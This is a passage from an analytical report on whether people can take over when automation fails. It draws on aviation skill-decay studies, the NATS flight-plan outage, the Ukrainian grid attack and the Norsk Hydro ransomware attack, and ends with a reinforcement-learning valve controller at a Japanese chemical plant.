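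Manufacturers had no agreed way to meet such a standard when GAMA published its proposals in May 2023. Its working group recommended that industry develop methods to document assumptions about crews, measure realistic response times and choose representative pilots. It also wanted tests to include surprise and the effects of other systems on the flight deck. The proposals are sensible, but GAMA represents companies that would have to use the methods, so regulators would need to check that the tests are hard enough.

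In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. If the result would be severe, the manufacturer may have to provide better warnings and evaluate the crew's response more carefully. The failure's grade does not automatically rise, and engineers may still assume that the crew will successfully complete an action that is recognisable and manageable. The FAA's 2024 rule lists four earlier NTSB recommendations that it addresses, but none of the seven from 2019.

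### When a rescue should lower the grade

Manufacturers have to take pilots into account. Crews do deal with failures, and the FAA accepts crew procedures as one way to make a design safe. If engineers assumed that pilots would never respond, they would have to add automatic protection against many more faults, and each addition could itself malfunction. MCAS was originally added to make the aircraft handle better.

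But the 737 MAX shows that expecting pilots to step in is a weak reason to grade a failure as less severe when they have only seconds to respond and a missed response is fatal. It would be better to grade the failure first as if nobody responded. If the result is catastrophic, the ban on single failures and the highest DAL should apply unless the manufacturer has strong evidence that pilots would respond correctly in time. That evidence should come from tests in which ordinary airline pilots face the real cause of the fault, with all the cockpit warnings it triggers and no advance notice.

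The test should also cover which working instruments and controls the fault leaves the pilots. On the Ethiopian flight, the sensor had corrupted the captain's instruments, and the switches that stopped MCAS also cut off the electric trim. A crew with several minutes to respond, reliable instruments and full control of the aircraft should count for much more in the test, provided it still has the manual skills the procedure needs.

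This approach would cost more, and some existing systems might not pass. It would mainly affect functions that can move the aircraft's controls, where the cost is easiest to justify. In the MCAS case, the main protection against a faulty sensor was comparing it with a second sensor the aircraft already carried.

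## Do operators keep the skill and attention to take over?

A crew with enough time and working controls can still fail if nobody remembers how to use the controls. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes this more likely. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is often the hardest part of the job, and automation has removed the everyday work that used to prepare people for it.

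The psychologist Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants. Her paper presents an argument with examples and no experiment of its own. The abilities she says people need to take over fall roughly into skill, attention and understanding.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. An operator who has only watched the automation for years may control the process like a beginner again. If the readings start to swing after a takeover, that person can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own control is causing the swings. Takeovers also tend to happen when the plant is behaving oddly, so they require more skill than usual.

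Operators lose attention sooner than they lose skill. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms to alert them to problems. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation can also hide a slow fault by correcting for it until it no longer can.

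Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without time to build that understanding. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned the process by running it manually, and that their successors would never have that experience.

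### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Airline pilots are a good group for testing these ideas because they train thoroughly and then fly mostly on automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. A second pilot carried out tasks on request but did not give advice or point out problems.

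The researchers tested hand control by varying how much help the pilots had. In the most automated condition, the autopilot flew the aircraft. In the second, pilots flew by hand, but the autothrottle managed the engines and the flight director showed them how to move the controls. In the third, they had neither the autopilot nor the flight director and worked from the basic instruments. The table gives the share of assigned speeds, altitudes and courses on which pilots made at least one significant error.

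| Phase and error | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: more than 10 knots off speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: more than 300 feet off altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: more than 10 knots off speed | Not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: off the descent path | Not tested | 0% | 13% |
| Missed approach: more than 10 knots off speed | Not tested | 6% | 38% |
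| Missed approach: off course | Not tested | 6% | 13% |

Pilots controlled their speed worse on basic instruments during the missed approach, the busy few minutes when they abandon a landing and climb away. This was the only statistically significant difference between the two conditions. (The paper's text reverses the conditions, but its table and odds ratio both support this result.) Elsewhere the pilots mostly flew well, although only two of the 16 ever practised without the flight director. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand flying as a little rusty but largely intact.

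The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which normally follows the route and shows it on a map, and asked the pilots to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon, and 15 could fly to it. But seven got the missed approach point wrong, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read a descent on the chart, said it aloud and then didn't make it, which left them thousands of feet too high. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of these errors.

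Pilots also had trouble diagnosing instrument failures. The researchers secretly switched off the system that warns of such failures and introduced three faults. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but only 69% checked the other altimeters and 75% strayed from their altitude. When the heading indicator was wrong, 56% worked out the fault. In the third case the researchers blocked the system that feeds every airspeed display, so none of the displays was correct. All but one of the pilots let the aircraft get slow enough to set off the stall warning. Fourteen of the 16 then lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

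To gauge attention, an experimenter in the study also asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes a companion study from the same sessions, which found that pilots' minds sometimes wandered during uneventful periods, when automation was supposed to give them time to plan ahead.

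These correlations don't show that daydreaming destroys skill, because pilots who found the tasks easy to follow may have had less trouble concentrating. The study also tested each pilot on one day, with no earlier scores and no comparison group that had flown without automation. It shows what these pilots could not do, but it can't measure how much skill they had lost. All 16 said they had learned beacon navigation thoroughly in their early training, and none still practised it, so forgetting is the most likely explanation.

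For manual fallback, the pattern matters more than the exact error rates. Most pilots in this group would pass a check that required them to hold a heading and altitude by hand, but the check would not detect the weaknesses that caused the serious errors.

### How fast different skills fade

Much of the research on forgetting comes from military and space programmes. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, reviews studies from 1948 to 1979. In one, Sitterley and Berge tested people on controlling a simulated spacecraft from launch to orbit and on its emergency procedures. Manual control declined only moderately during the first three months without practice and seemed to reach its lowest point at about four months. Memory for procedures was much worse after one month and declined sharply again by the fourth.

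Several other experiments found the same difference. People kept their skill at one complex tracking task, continuously steering towards a target, for more than a year. Mengelkoch and colleagues tested trainees' instrument flying after four months without practice and found that they had lost more of the procedures than of the hand control. They had also lost more of the emergency procedures than of those used in ordinary flying.

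People do not always forget procedures quickly. In one experiment, people learned an industrial painting process with 83 steps and 24 numerical settings, and their performance had not declined significantly 70 days later. A 1976 review concluded that procedural skills fade no faster than hand control when the tasks are equally well organised. A sequence in which each step leads naturally to the next is probably easier to remember than an arbitrary list, so plant owners have a reason to simplify their manual procedures as well as rehearse them.

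Thorough initial training helped people keep their skills in almost all of this research. In a simulated space mission, people who had practised 60 times lost twice as much skill as those who had practised 120 times. Relearning is also quick, usually taking less than half as many attempts as the original training. Sitterley and Berge's volunteers improved after a single warm-up and were proficient again after five. But an operator in a real takeover gets no warm-up, so fast relearning is most useful when people know in advance that they will have to work by hand, for example during a planned control system outage.

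The studies are a limited guide to automated plants and aircraft. Many used students and simple laboratory tasks. They also mostly measured what happens when people stop doing a task altogether, whereas pilots and control room operators still watch the automation do it. Casner and colleagues thought watching could preserve some skill if people actively followed what the automation was doing, but their results suggest that many pilots don't.

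### Operators outside the loop

An operator who keeps every skill can still respond badly without knowing what is happening at that moment. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, and they call a person who has lost touch with an automated process "out of the loop". Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. When the system failed, participants with less awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one.

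This finding suggests that people take over less well from more automated systems. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend that view in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA stands for degree of automation, which increases when a machine does more of a task or gives the person less say in it. The lumberjack effect is named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. Under this effect, people with more automation perform better and have less work while everything functions, but they do worse when the automation fails.

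A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, ranking the conditions in each by degree of automation and by how well people performed. A higher degree of automation went with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51) but worse performance when people had to return to manual control (-0.34). People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall, although some experiments found no change and two found a rise.

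Manual performance after a failure seemed to suffer most when automation went beyond gathering and interpreting information and began to choose actions. If a ship's system plots nearby vessels and predicts their paths, the officer still has to decide on a turn. If it also selects the turn, the officer no longer has that reason to think the problem through. In experiments where automation chose actions, its correlation with manual performance after a failure was -0.90. This figure appears to come from only two studies, so it is better treated as a promising lead than as a design rule.

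### The dispute over realistic control rooms

The main challenge to this research comes from Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they argue that a scale running from less automation to more predicts very little about skilled crews doing complex work, though they do not deny that automation can cause trouble for operators. They trace their doubts to a series of studies that began in 1997 and covered trust, teamwork and automated procedures.

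In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning rightly point out that the meta-analysis classed only four of its 18 studies as using people other than students, and that the military personnel in one of those four were working outside their expertise. Only one of the studies without students measured how people performed after returning to manual control. It tested air traffic controllers and found no significant effect. Students who learned a task that morning have little skill to lose and no experience of how the system normally behaves, so they may be a poor guide to how a licensed crew would perform.

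*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a direct test of the lumberjack effect. Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a plant's control room, while the researchers varied how much of the procedure a computerised system performed. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the effect predicts. The expected differences in workload and in handling failures did not appear.

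Wickens and colleagues object to the test on several grounds. One of the two most important is that a valve in the plant failed to close, while the system that helped the crews kept working. Automation that guides people through a procedure may well help them cope with a broken valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the guidance itself disappears or gives wrong instructions, which this experiment did not include.

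The other disagreement is about awareness. The nuclear study measured how well operators judged which plant readings were important, while Wickens and colleagues wanted to know whether operators could say what those readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

The sample was also small, at eight crews. Even if more automation really did slow crews down, and six of the eight were slower with it, a simple count would not be strong evidence of the effect. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 29% of the time. The published analysis used more information than a simple count, so it was more sensitive, but finding no difference among eight crews is still weak evidence that there is none. The crews' own ratings did suggest more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation,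 and Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight.

Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the meaning of failure in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses three aviation safety events to argue that researchers often define it too narrowly. The criticism is fair, because a definition limited to automation that breaks down would exclude cases in which the crew faced a machine that was working as designed but doing the wrong thing. The Manawanui's autopilot held its heading as designed, and MCAS responded to a false reading as its software specified.

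Automation is also hard to rank by level in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the FAA on airlines that had taught pilots a fixed hierarchy of automation levels. Several of the airlines dropped it because pilots can switch the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle on and off in many combinations. The 747 experiment hints at the same problem. During the arrival, pilots missed more speeds with partial automation than with either more or less of it, though the differences were not statistically significant.

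Manual fallback depends on how a professional crew performs when heavy automation of a complex plant suddenly stops or starts giving wrong instructions, and neither side has shown this. The laboratory studies give good reason to expect some difficulty, but the nuclear study is a reason not to assume that automation always leaves experts less aware. An owner who wants credit for a manual fallback would do better to disable the automation in a simulator and time their own crews than to rely on either result.

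### Practising by hand

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Some operators may do this willingly. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

Regulators have given pilots similar advice. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) reports that in 2013 Europe's aviation safety agency recommended manual flying in recurrent training and, where practical, on ordinary flights. In 2017 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots disconnect the autopilot when it is safe. Leonidov, who works for the airline VietJet Air, also analysed 73 incidents and accidents from 2010 to 2024 in which crews lost control of an airliner. In 41 of them, reports mentioned weak manual skills, late recognition of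 the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. These are different problems, and more manual flying would not necessarily cure late recognition.

Practice has to include the skills that fade. Most of the pilots Casner and colleagues studied already flew without the autopilot at least sometimes, but they usually kept the flight director on, so they didn't have to work out which way to steer. Casner and colleagues doubt that flying this way keeps instrument skills sharp, and it does even less for navigation. A more useful exercise would be to fly without the autopilot, flight director or map display and work out the next step from a chart. In a plant, the equivalent would be to run a unit from local gauges, without the control room's trend displays or automatic advice.

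Occasional practice may also be a poor substitute for regular work. Gawron describes a 1967 study of military pilots, some of whom had flying duties while others flew only to stay proficient. The second group showed more deficiencies in everything from take-off to landing, and those who had flown only for proficiency for two years or more did worst. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that a few hours of practice preserve every skill.

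Manual operation also carries risk. In the 747 simulator, pilots missed 2% of their assigned altitudes during the arrival with the autopilot on and 10% without it. Practising in good weather and light traffic makes sense, but it doesn't prepare people to take over in bad conditions, which they need to practise in a simulator.

### Drills with surprise failures

Instructors can use a simulator to introduce faults that would be too dangerous to create in a real plant or aircraft. Bainbridge recommended using events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. Nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general ways of investigating a problem. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in training operators to follow instructions and then relying on them to act intelligently when the instructions don't cover a situation.

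Existing training may be too predictable to prepare pilots for unfamiliar failures. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the others with any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may practise a few familiar failures, so pilots learn only those cases. The comparison involves very few people, but it is a reason to check what a drill teaches before relying on it.

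Leonidov concludes in a review that training with realistic automation failures helps maintain manual skills. The review cites three works for this, but one of them, Bainbridge's paper, reports no trial of such training. Surprise drills are still a sensible choice, because a real takeover begins with a surprise. The best way to judge them would be to train one group of crews on varied, unannounced faults and another on the same number of familiar ones, then test both several months later on a fault neither had seen.

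Some of this training can be done on equipment cheaper than a full simulator. In one of the older studies Gawron reviews, army trainees learned to operate a missile launch console using fully working equipment, equipment without power, or a reproduction. All three groups remembered the procedure equally well. In another, people who rehearsed a spacecraft landing on a static display had no crashes and no significant loss of skill after four months. Bainbridge thought simple simulators were enough to teach how a process behaves, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. A company could therefore have operators rehearse procedures often on cheap equipment and save the full simulator for practising fast control and confusing faults.

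### Displays that keep people involved

Better displays might reduce how much people need to remember. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested displays that showed operators what the automation was doing. These helped when the automation controlled individual pieces of equipment. The benefits did not appear in a third experiment, where the automation carried out the steps of a procedure. That is discouraging, because this kind of automation takes over more of the operator's thinking.

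A display also works only if somebody looks at it, and nobody on the John S. McCain's bridge noticed the mismatched throttles. Bainbridge expected operators to ignore a screen for checking the computer if the computer almost never fails. Adding artificial failures to keep operators alert could make them stop trusting the system. Casner and colleagues recommend more active monitoring, but they question whether people can get much better at watching a machine that seldom goes wrong.

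Giving operators decisions to make may work better than giving them more to watch. The meta-analysis suggests leaving them some part in choosing and carrying out actions when a return to manual control is a serious concern. A control system could show the likely effects of two valve settings and let the operator pick one. This would give up some of the speed and accuracy that justified the automation. It can also add work without improving safety. Bainbridge describes a study in which performance got worse with computer help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's.

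### How often people need to practise

In a reliable plant, ordinary work doesn't give operators enough practice at taking over. In the earlier petrol tank example, the level control loop fails once every ten years. If five shift teams share the job, each team would see that failure about once in 50 years, which is longer than a career. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

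No study establishes a safe interval between practice sessions for every job, and official rules differ widely. Casner and colleagues report that US pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments. Leonidov finds that airline rules don't require pilots to practice manual flying more often than at the annual proficiency check, which usually includes it only briefly. On ships, SOLAS requires an emergency steering drill every three months.

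The older experiments suggest that three months between practice sessions is a reasonable starting point for well-learned manual control. That is probably too long for emergency procedures, because skill in them can fade within a month. Rehearsing these procedures monthly on a simple trainer, with full exercises a few times a year, would fit the evidence better than one long annual session. But these intervals are extrapolated from 1970s spacecraft simulators to modern crews, and they could be too long or too short.

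For now, there is reason to doubt formulas that give precise practice intervals. Leonidov derives intervals from a forgetting curve, but bases the rate for mental skills on a 30% decline over four months that Casner and colleagues did not measure. A company can get better figures by testing different crews without warning one, three and six months after their last practice. If crews fail at three months, they need to practise more often, or the safety assessment should stop relying on them to take over.

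## How much can be run by hand, how soon and for how long?

A crew that remembers every procedure may still be too slow to replace the automation or too small to do all of its work. An owner who relies on a manual fallback needs to know how soon people can start, what share of normal output they can manage, and how long they can keep it up.

### Time available and time required

US nuclear regulators concentrate on how soon people can act. When a power station's safety analysis relies on an operator action, engineers compare the time available with the time required. The time available runs from the start of the event until the plant would pass a safety limit if nobody acted, and is usually calculated with a model of the plant. The time required covers noticing the problem, deciding what to do and finishing the job, and is best measured with crews in a simulator. The owner should count on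 the action in the analysis only if crews would finish with time to spare.

The time available and the time operators need are both uncertain. Suppose the model gives operators 30 minutes, and crews in the simulator take 16 minutes on average but the slowest takes 22. The margin is 14 minutes on average but only eight for the slowest crew, and an error in the model could reduce it further. When the NRC published draft guidance on crediting manual actions in 2009, reviewers asked for more advice on handling uncertainty in both times.

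The time people need to take over depends on the action, so a single minimum time for every plant would be of limited use. Ten minutes may be ample for closing one valve from the control room but far too short for a long procedure. A 1997 NRC notice describes emergency pumps that draw cooling water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, the pumps have to switch to another source without interrupting the flow to the reactor core. At one plant, some valves moved automatically, but operators also had to complete more than ten steps by hand, starting when the low-level alarm sounded. If each step took 30 seconds, ten of them would take five minutes, plus the time needed to notice the alarm. Designers can give the crew more time by setting the alarm to sound at a higher water level.

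One successful attempt by a crew shows only that a manual action is feasible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has guidance for assessing whether manual actions after a fire are also reliable, which draws on a 1994 American standard for operators' response times. The NRC also reviews the human factors when a plant change that could affect safety replaces an automatic action with a manual one, or alters the timing or workload of an existing action.

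A single hidden design error in software can cause a common-cause failure across a digital safety system. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* covers such errors. Operators can provide the backup only if their controls and instruments work without the faulty software.

This method suits a single emergency action that takes minutes. It does not measure how much ordinary work people can do without the automation, or how many days they can keep doing it. Three large failures provide some figures.

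| Failure | Time to start | Share of normal output | Time spent working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| British flight-plan processing, 2023 | Almost immediate | About 8% of flight plans | About six hours |
| Ukrainian electricity distribution, 2015 | Three to six hours to restore supply | Supply restored to all customers | More than two months |
| Norsk Hydro's extrusion plants, 2019 | Several plants stopped on the first day | About 50% after three days | Several weeks |

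### Sixty flight plans an hour

Air traffic controllers need to know an aircraft's route, height and timing before it enters British airspace. Airlines file this information in flight plans, which a program at NATS, the company that controls en-route traffic over the UK, converts for the controllers' system. The program failed on 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year.

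The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Its plan included a waypoint in North Dakota with the same three-letter code as one in northern France. The flight-planning program confused the two, calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it, and shut itself down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software on the same type of hardware, received the same plan and also shut down, so both were down within about 20 seconds.

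Staff could enter plans by hand, but at only about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. NATS's centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for this, because staff normally used them only to correct the few plans the program rejected. At that rate, with all seven in use, each plan took about seven minutes. A second centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but its staff had not trained to enter complete plans.

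At first, stored data made up for most of the shortfall, because the controllers' system held flight data for the next four hours. The data became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes, speeds and departure times, and staff had to spend most of their effort updating the data on flights already in the air. NATS therefore began limiting traffic at 11:00, two and a half hours after the failure. It allowed 360 flights an hour, about three quarters of the expected demand, then cut this to 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

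NATS found no flight safety incidents resulting from the failure. In that sense the manual fallback worked, because traffic fell to a level people could handle, but the fallback did little to keep passengers moving. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the review panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

NATS estimated that a manual reserve able to match 80% of the program's capacity would need about 200 extra staff, working around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. On these figures, the reserve would pay for itself if it fully prevented one such loss every seven to nine years. The program had run for almost five years without causing delays, but that record is too short to show how often such a failure is likely.

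NATS also argued that so much manual entry would cause more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that a full manual reserve was not justified on safety or cost grounds, but told NATS to look at smaller improvements. The safety argument is stronger than the cost argument, because airlines alone lost about £65 million and a comparison based only on NATS's own budget would undervalue the reserve.

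Storing more data would not have helped much either. NATS says manual entry falls too far behind after about two hours, however much data the system holds at the start.

Shortening the failure might have been cheaper. NATS did not contact the software's manufacturer until more than four hours after the program stopped, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found a solution within 30 minutes. An earlier call might not have produced an answer so quickly, because NATS's engineers had ruled out several causes by the time they called. But the engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. Manual entry and stored data give engineers time to make repairs, and NATS lost much of that time waiting for the right people.

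### Closing breakers in Ukraine

Ukraine's electricity distributors were much slower to start working by hand, but they restored the whole service. On 23 December 2015 attackers broke into the control systems of three regional companies and opened breakers, the switches that connect power lines, at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power.

ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's team for industrial cyber security, draws on interviews with staff at the power companies. The attackers locked operators out of their workstations, and the operators could only watch on their screens as the breakers opened. The attackers also corrupted devices that carried commands to the substations. The companies had to replace these devices, so operators could not have closed all the breakers remotely even if they had regained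 control of their workstations.

The companies sent people to the substations to switch the equipment to manual and close the breakers. According to SANS, a cyber security training organisation, this restored all service within three to six hours. The attackers had tried to slow the work by disrupting telephones and backup power. At one company they cut off internal calls to regional offices and substations, which shows how much a manual fallback can depend on working telephones.

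Restoring power also suited manual work because a closed breaker stays closed without further adjustment. The Ukrainian crews did not have to do by hand everything the automatic systems did. Balancing a grid's supply and demand by hand during a sudden disturbance is much harder, as the Wyoming breakdown showed.

ICS-CERT found that the companies had no plan for such an attack but recovered quickly because their staff had experience of manual operation. A plan might still have saved time. Customers were also used to interruptions. Sobczak and Behr (2016) report in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that Ukrainians had lived with electricity rationing for much of the 1990s, and that hospitals and important government buildings had their own generators.

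Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says the companies were still running substations by hand more than two months after power was restored, because they could not operate the breakers remotely. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would take 150 eight-hour shifts a day. The companies staffed only the substations that needed it, so the actual number of shifts may have been lower, but even a much smaller effort takes people away from maintenance and repairs.

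Other countries may not be able to copy this recovery. SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might fail to restore large parts of their systems by hand, and ICS-CERT thought this was generally true of American infrastructure. The outage also reached only a very small share of Ukraine's electricity users, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). A company that can send crews to 50 substations may have far too few people for 500.

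### Making aluminium without the order book

At the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, missing information did more damage than a shortage of staff. On 19 March 2019 ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, spread through the company's computers. Hydro refused to pay and shut down its networks to contain the attack. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) finds that the ransomware did not directly affect the systems controlling the machinery.

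Even so, the effect varied widely between divisions. On the first day, Hydro reported normal production in energy, bauxite and alumina. Its smelters and remelting plants also kept running, with more manual work at the remelting plants and the Norwegian smelters. Several plants that roll aluminium into sheet or extrude it (press it through a shaped opening) stopped because staff could not connect to the production systems.

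Three days later, rolling was back to normal with more manual work, but extrusion was at about half its usual capacity (Hydro, 2019). By 5 April, three of the extrusion division's units were averaging about 90% and the fourth about 75% (Claims Journal).

Extrusion probably suffered most because its plants make parts to order for carmakers, builders and other customers. Smelter workers can pour standard metal for some time without knowing who will buy it, but extrusion workers need to know which shape to make next. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Hydro's head of information security, Torstein Gimnes Are, says the factories lost access to customer lists and order books. A rival extruder told Argus that Hydro also could not ship metal because it no longer had customers' order numbers and addresses.

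A plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium avoided most of this trouble because its sales manager, who distrusted the computer system, printed out all the orders every Monday. The plant could carry on almost as normal from a ring binder, while staff elsewhere searched wastepaper baskets for printed customer details. This account covers only one plant and comes from Hydro's own executives, but it is easy to see why the binder worked, and a weekly printout costs very little. Hydro's hydropower stations escaped because Norwegian regulations required their systems to be separate from the company's main computer network.

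Some plants also lacked people who could work the machines. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communication, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that some equipment was so automated that nobody in the workforce had run it by hand. Retired employees returned to help. They knew the old paper system, according to Briggs in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*. Molland would not go as far as headlines saying pensioners had saved the company, but he concluded that Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" and should put some manual controls back.

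Bainbridge had worried about this kind of dependence. Hydro was lucky that enough retirees were available and willing to help. A plant that has been automated for 40 years may have no such retirees.

Molland compares the experience of most of the company to throwing out every computer and mobile phone and carrying on for six to eight weeks. Hydro's *Cyber attack* says every division except extrusion kept production close to normal, although the manual procedures took a lot of work. Output figures alone would therefore miss much of the strain on staff.

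Nearly half of the year's estimated financial damage came in the first week. Hydro (2019) put that week's cost at 300 million to 350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost sales and margins in extrusion. Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019 firm response in weak markets* estimated 650 million to 750 million kroner for the whole year. Hydro's executives have since put the documented losses above 800 million. Hydro would probably have saved more money by having its orders on paper on the first morning than by being able to work by hand for an extra month.

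### Practising before the failure

After the Ukrainian attack, ICS-CERT advised infrastructure owners to write and practise plans for operating safely, or shutting down, while the control system actively interferes. Plants that adopt AI will need the same practice if they rely on the manual option that CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend.

Jeffries and colleagues recommend exercises in which operators lose control of the equipment or can no longer see what it is doing. They also recommend training at alternative sites and keeping documents that people can reach without the network. These are sensible additions because, if the computers stay on during a drill, staff may look up an order, a valve number or a colleague's telephone number that they would not have in a real failure.

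Few drills last long enough to show how long people could keep running things by hand. An owner could run one production line by hand for a full day, including two shift changes, and record how long it took to start, how much it produced and how many mistakes people made. The drill would show whether the next shift can take over from paper notes and how many people the work takes, which the owner could compare with the number who could realistically keep coming in. A day would not reveal everything that goes wrong in the sixth week.

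### When stopping is safer

Stopping the equipment is better than running it by hand if people cannot keep up with the process and the equipment can stop safely, as with a ship's boiler. Stopping is also better when operators can't trust their readings and have no independent gauges. After an attack on the control system, a skilled operator who follows false readings could cause the accident that the fallback is meant to prevent.

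In May 2021, ransomware reached the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline company. Jeffries and colleagues report that the company halted the whole pipeline to limit the effect of the attack, and needed five days to restart it safely. Stopping a pipeline is usually safer than running it without knowing what is happening inside, but customers go without fuel until it restarts. The decision to stop should therefore take into account the time needed to restart, which may be days.

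Stopping can be dangerous. Molland told Briggs that an uncontrolled loss of power to Hydro's heavy machinery could cause serious accidents, and that sudden stoppages could release pollution. Such a plant needs enough manual control to shut down in an orderly way, even if nobody plans to run production by hand. At an electricity distributor, a power cut may put customers at risk even if the equipment is safe, so the Ukrainian companies had good reason to accept the risks of running without a central control room.

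Operators can often take a middle course and reduce the work until people can handle it. NATS did this by limiting departures, a ship's crew can slow down, and a factory can run one line instead of five. But the reduction has to begin early. NATS could not hold back aircraft already flying or those leaving from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions, so it had to impose limits well before its stored data ran out. The time it takes to reduce the load therefore counts as part of the time required, as does the time a nuclear crew takes to close a valve.

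## What changes when the controller is a learned model?

The automation in the earlier cases followed rules that engineers had written. A learned component often comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually chooses the high-scoring ones more often. The best-documented industrial example is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. A reinforcement-learning controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, has set two valves on a distillation column at the plant since 2022.

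### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The liquid in it has to stay near a set level, because swings can spoil the product. The plant heats the column with as much waste heat as it can and also with steam, which costs money. Rain or snow can suddenly change the air temperature and disturb the process.

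Most industrial control loops use a PID controller, which adjusts a valve according to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. It works poorly when several disturbances occur at once, and this column also had competing targets of a steady level, good product and low steam use. Staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* had also tried advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to set targets for the PID loops. Neither method worked well enough, so operators set the valves by hand, about every 15 minutes according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

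Yokogawa (2022) describes how it developed the controller with JSR, which then owned the plant. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the algorithm on it. Training took only 30 to 40 learning cycles, according to slides in Yokogawa's *From Automation to Autonomy AI Driven Process Control* (2026). The engineers then tested the controller on past operating data, partly to see what it would have done when problems occurred. They also tested it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, the engineers retrained it. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted.

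On 17 January 2022 the controller began to move the valves itself. It ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Operators would have made about 3,400 rounds of adjustments in that time, at one every 15 minutes. Some of them were nervous because the controller moved the valves in ways they had not thought of, and several phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it.

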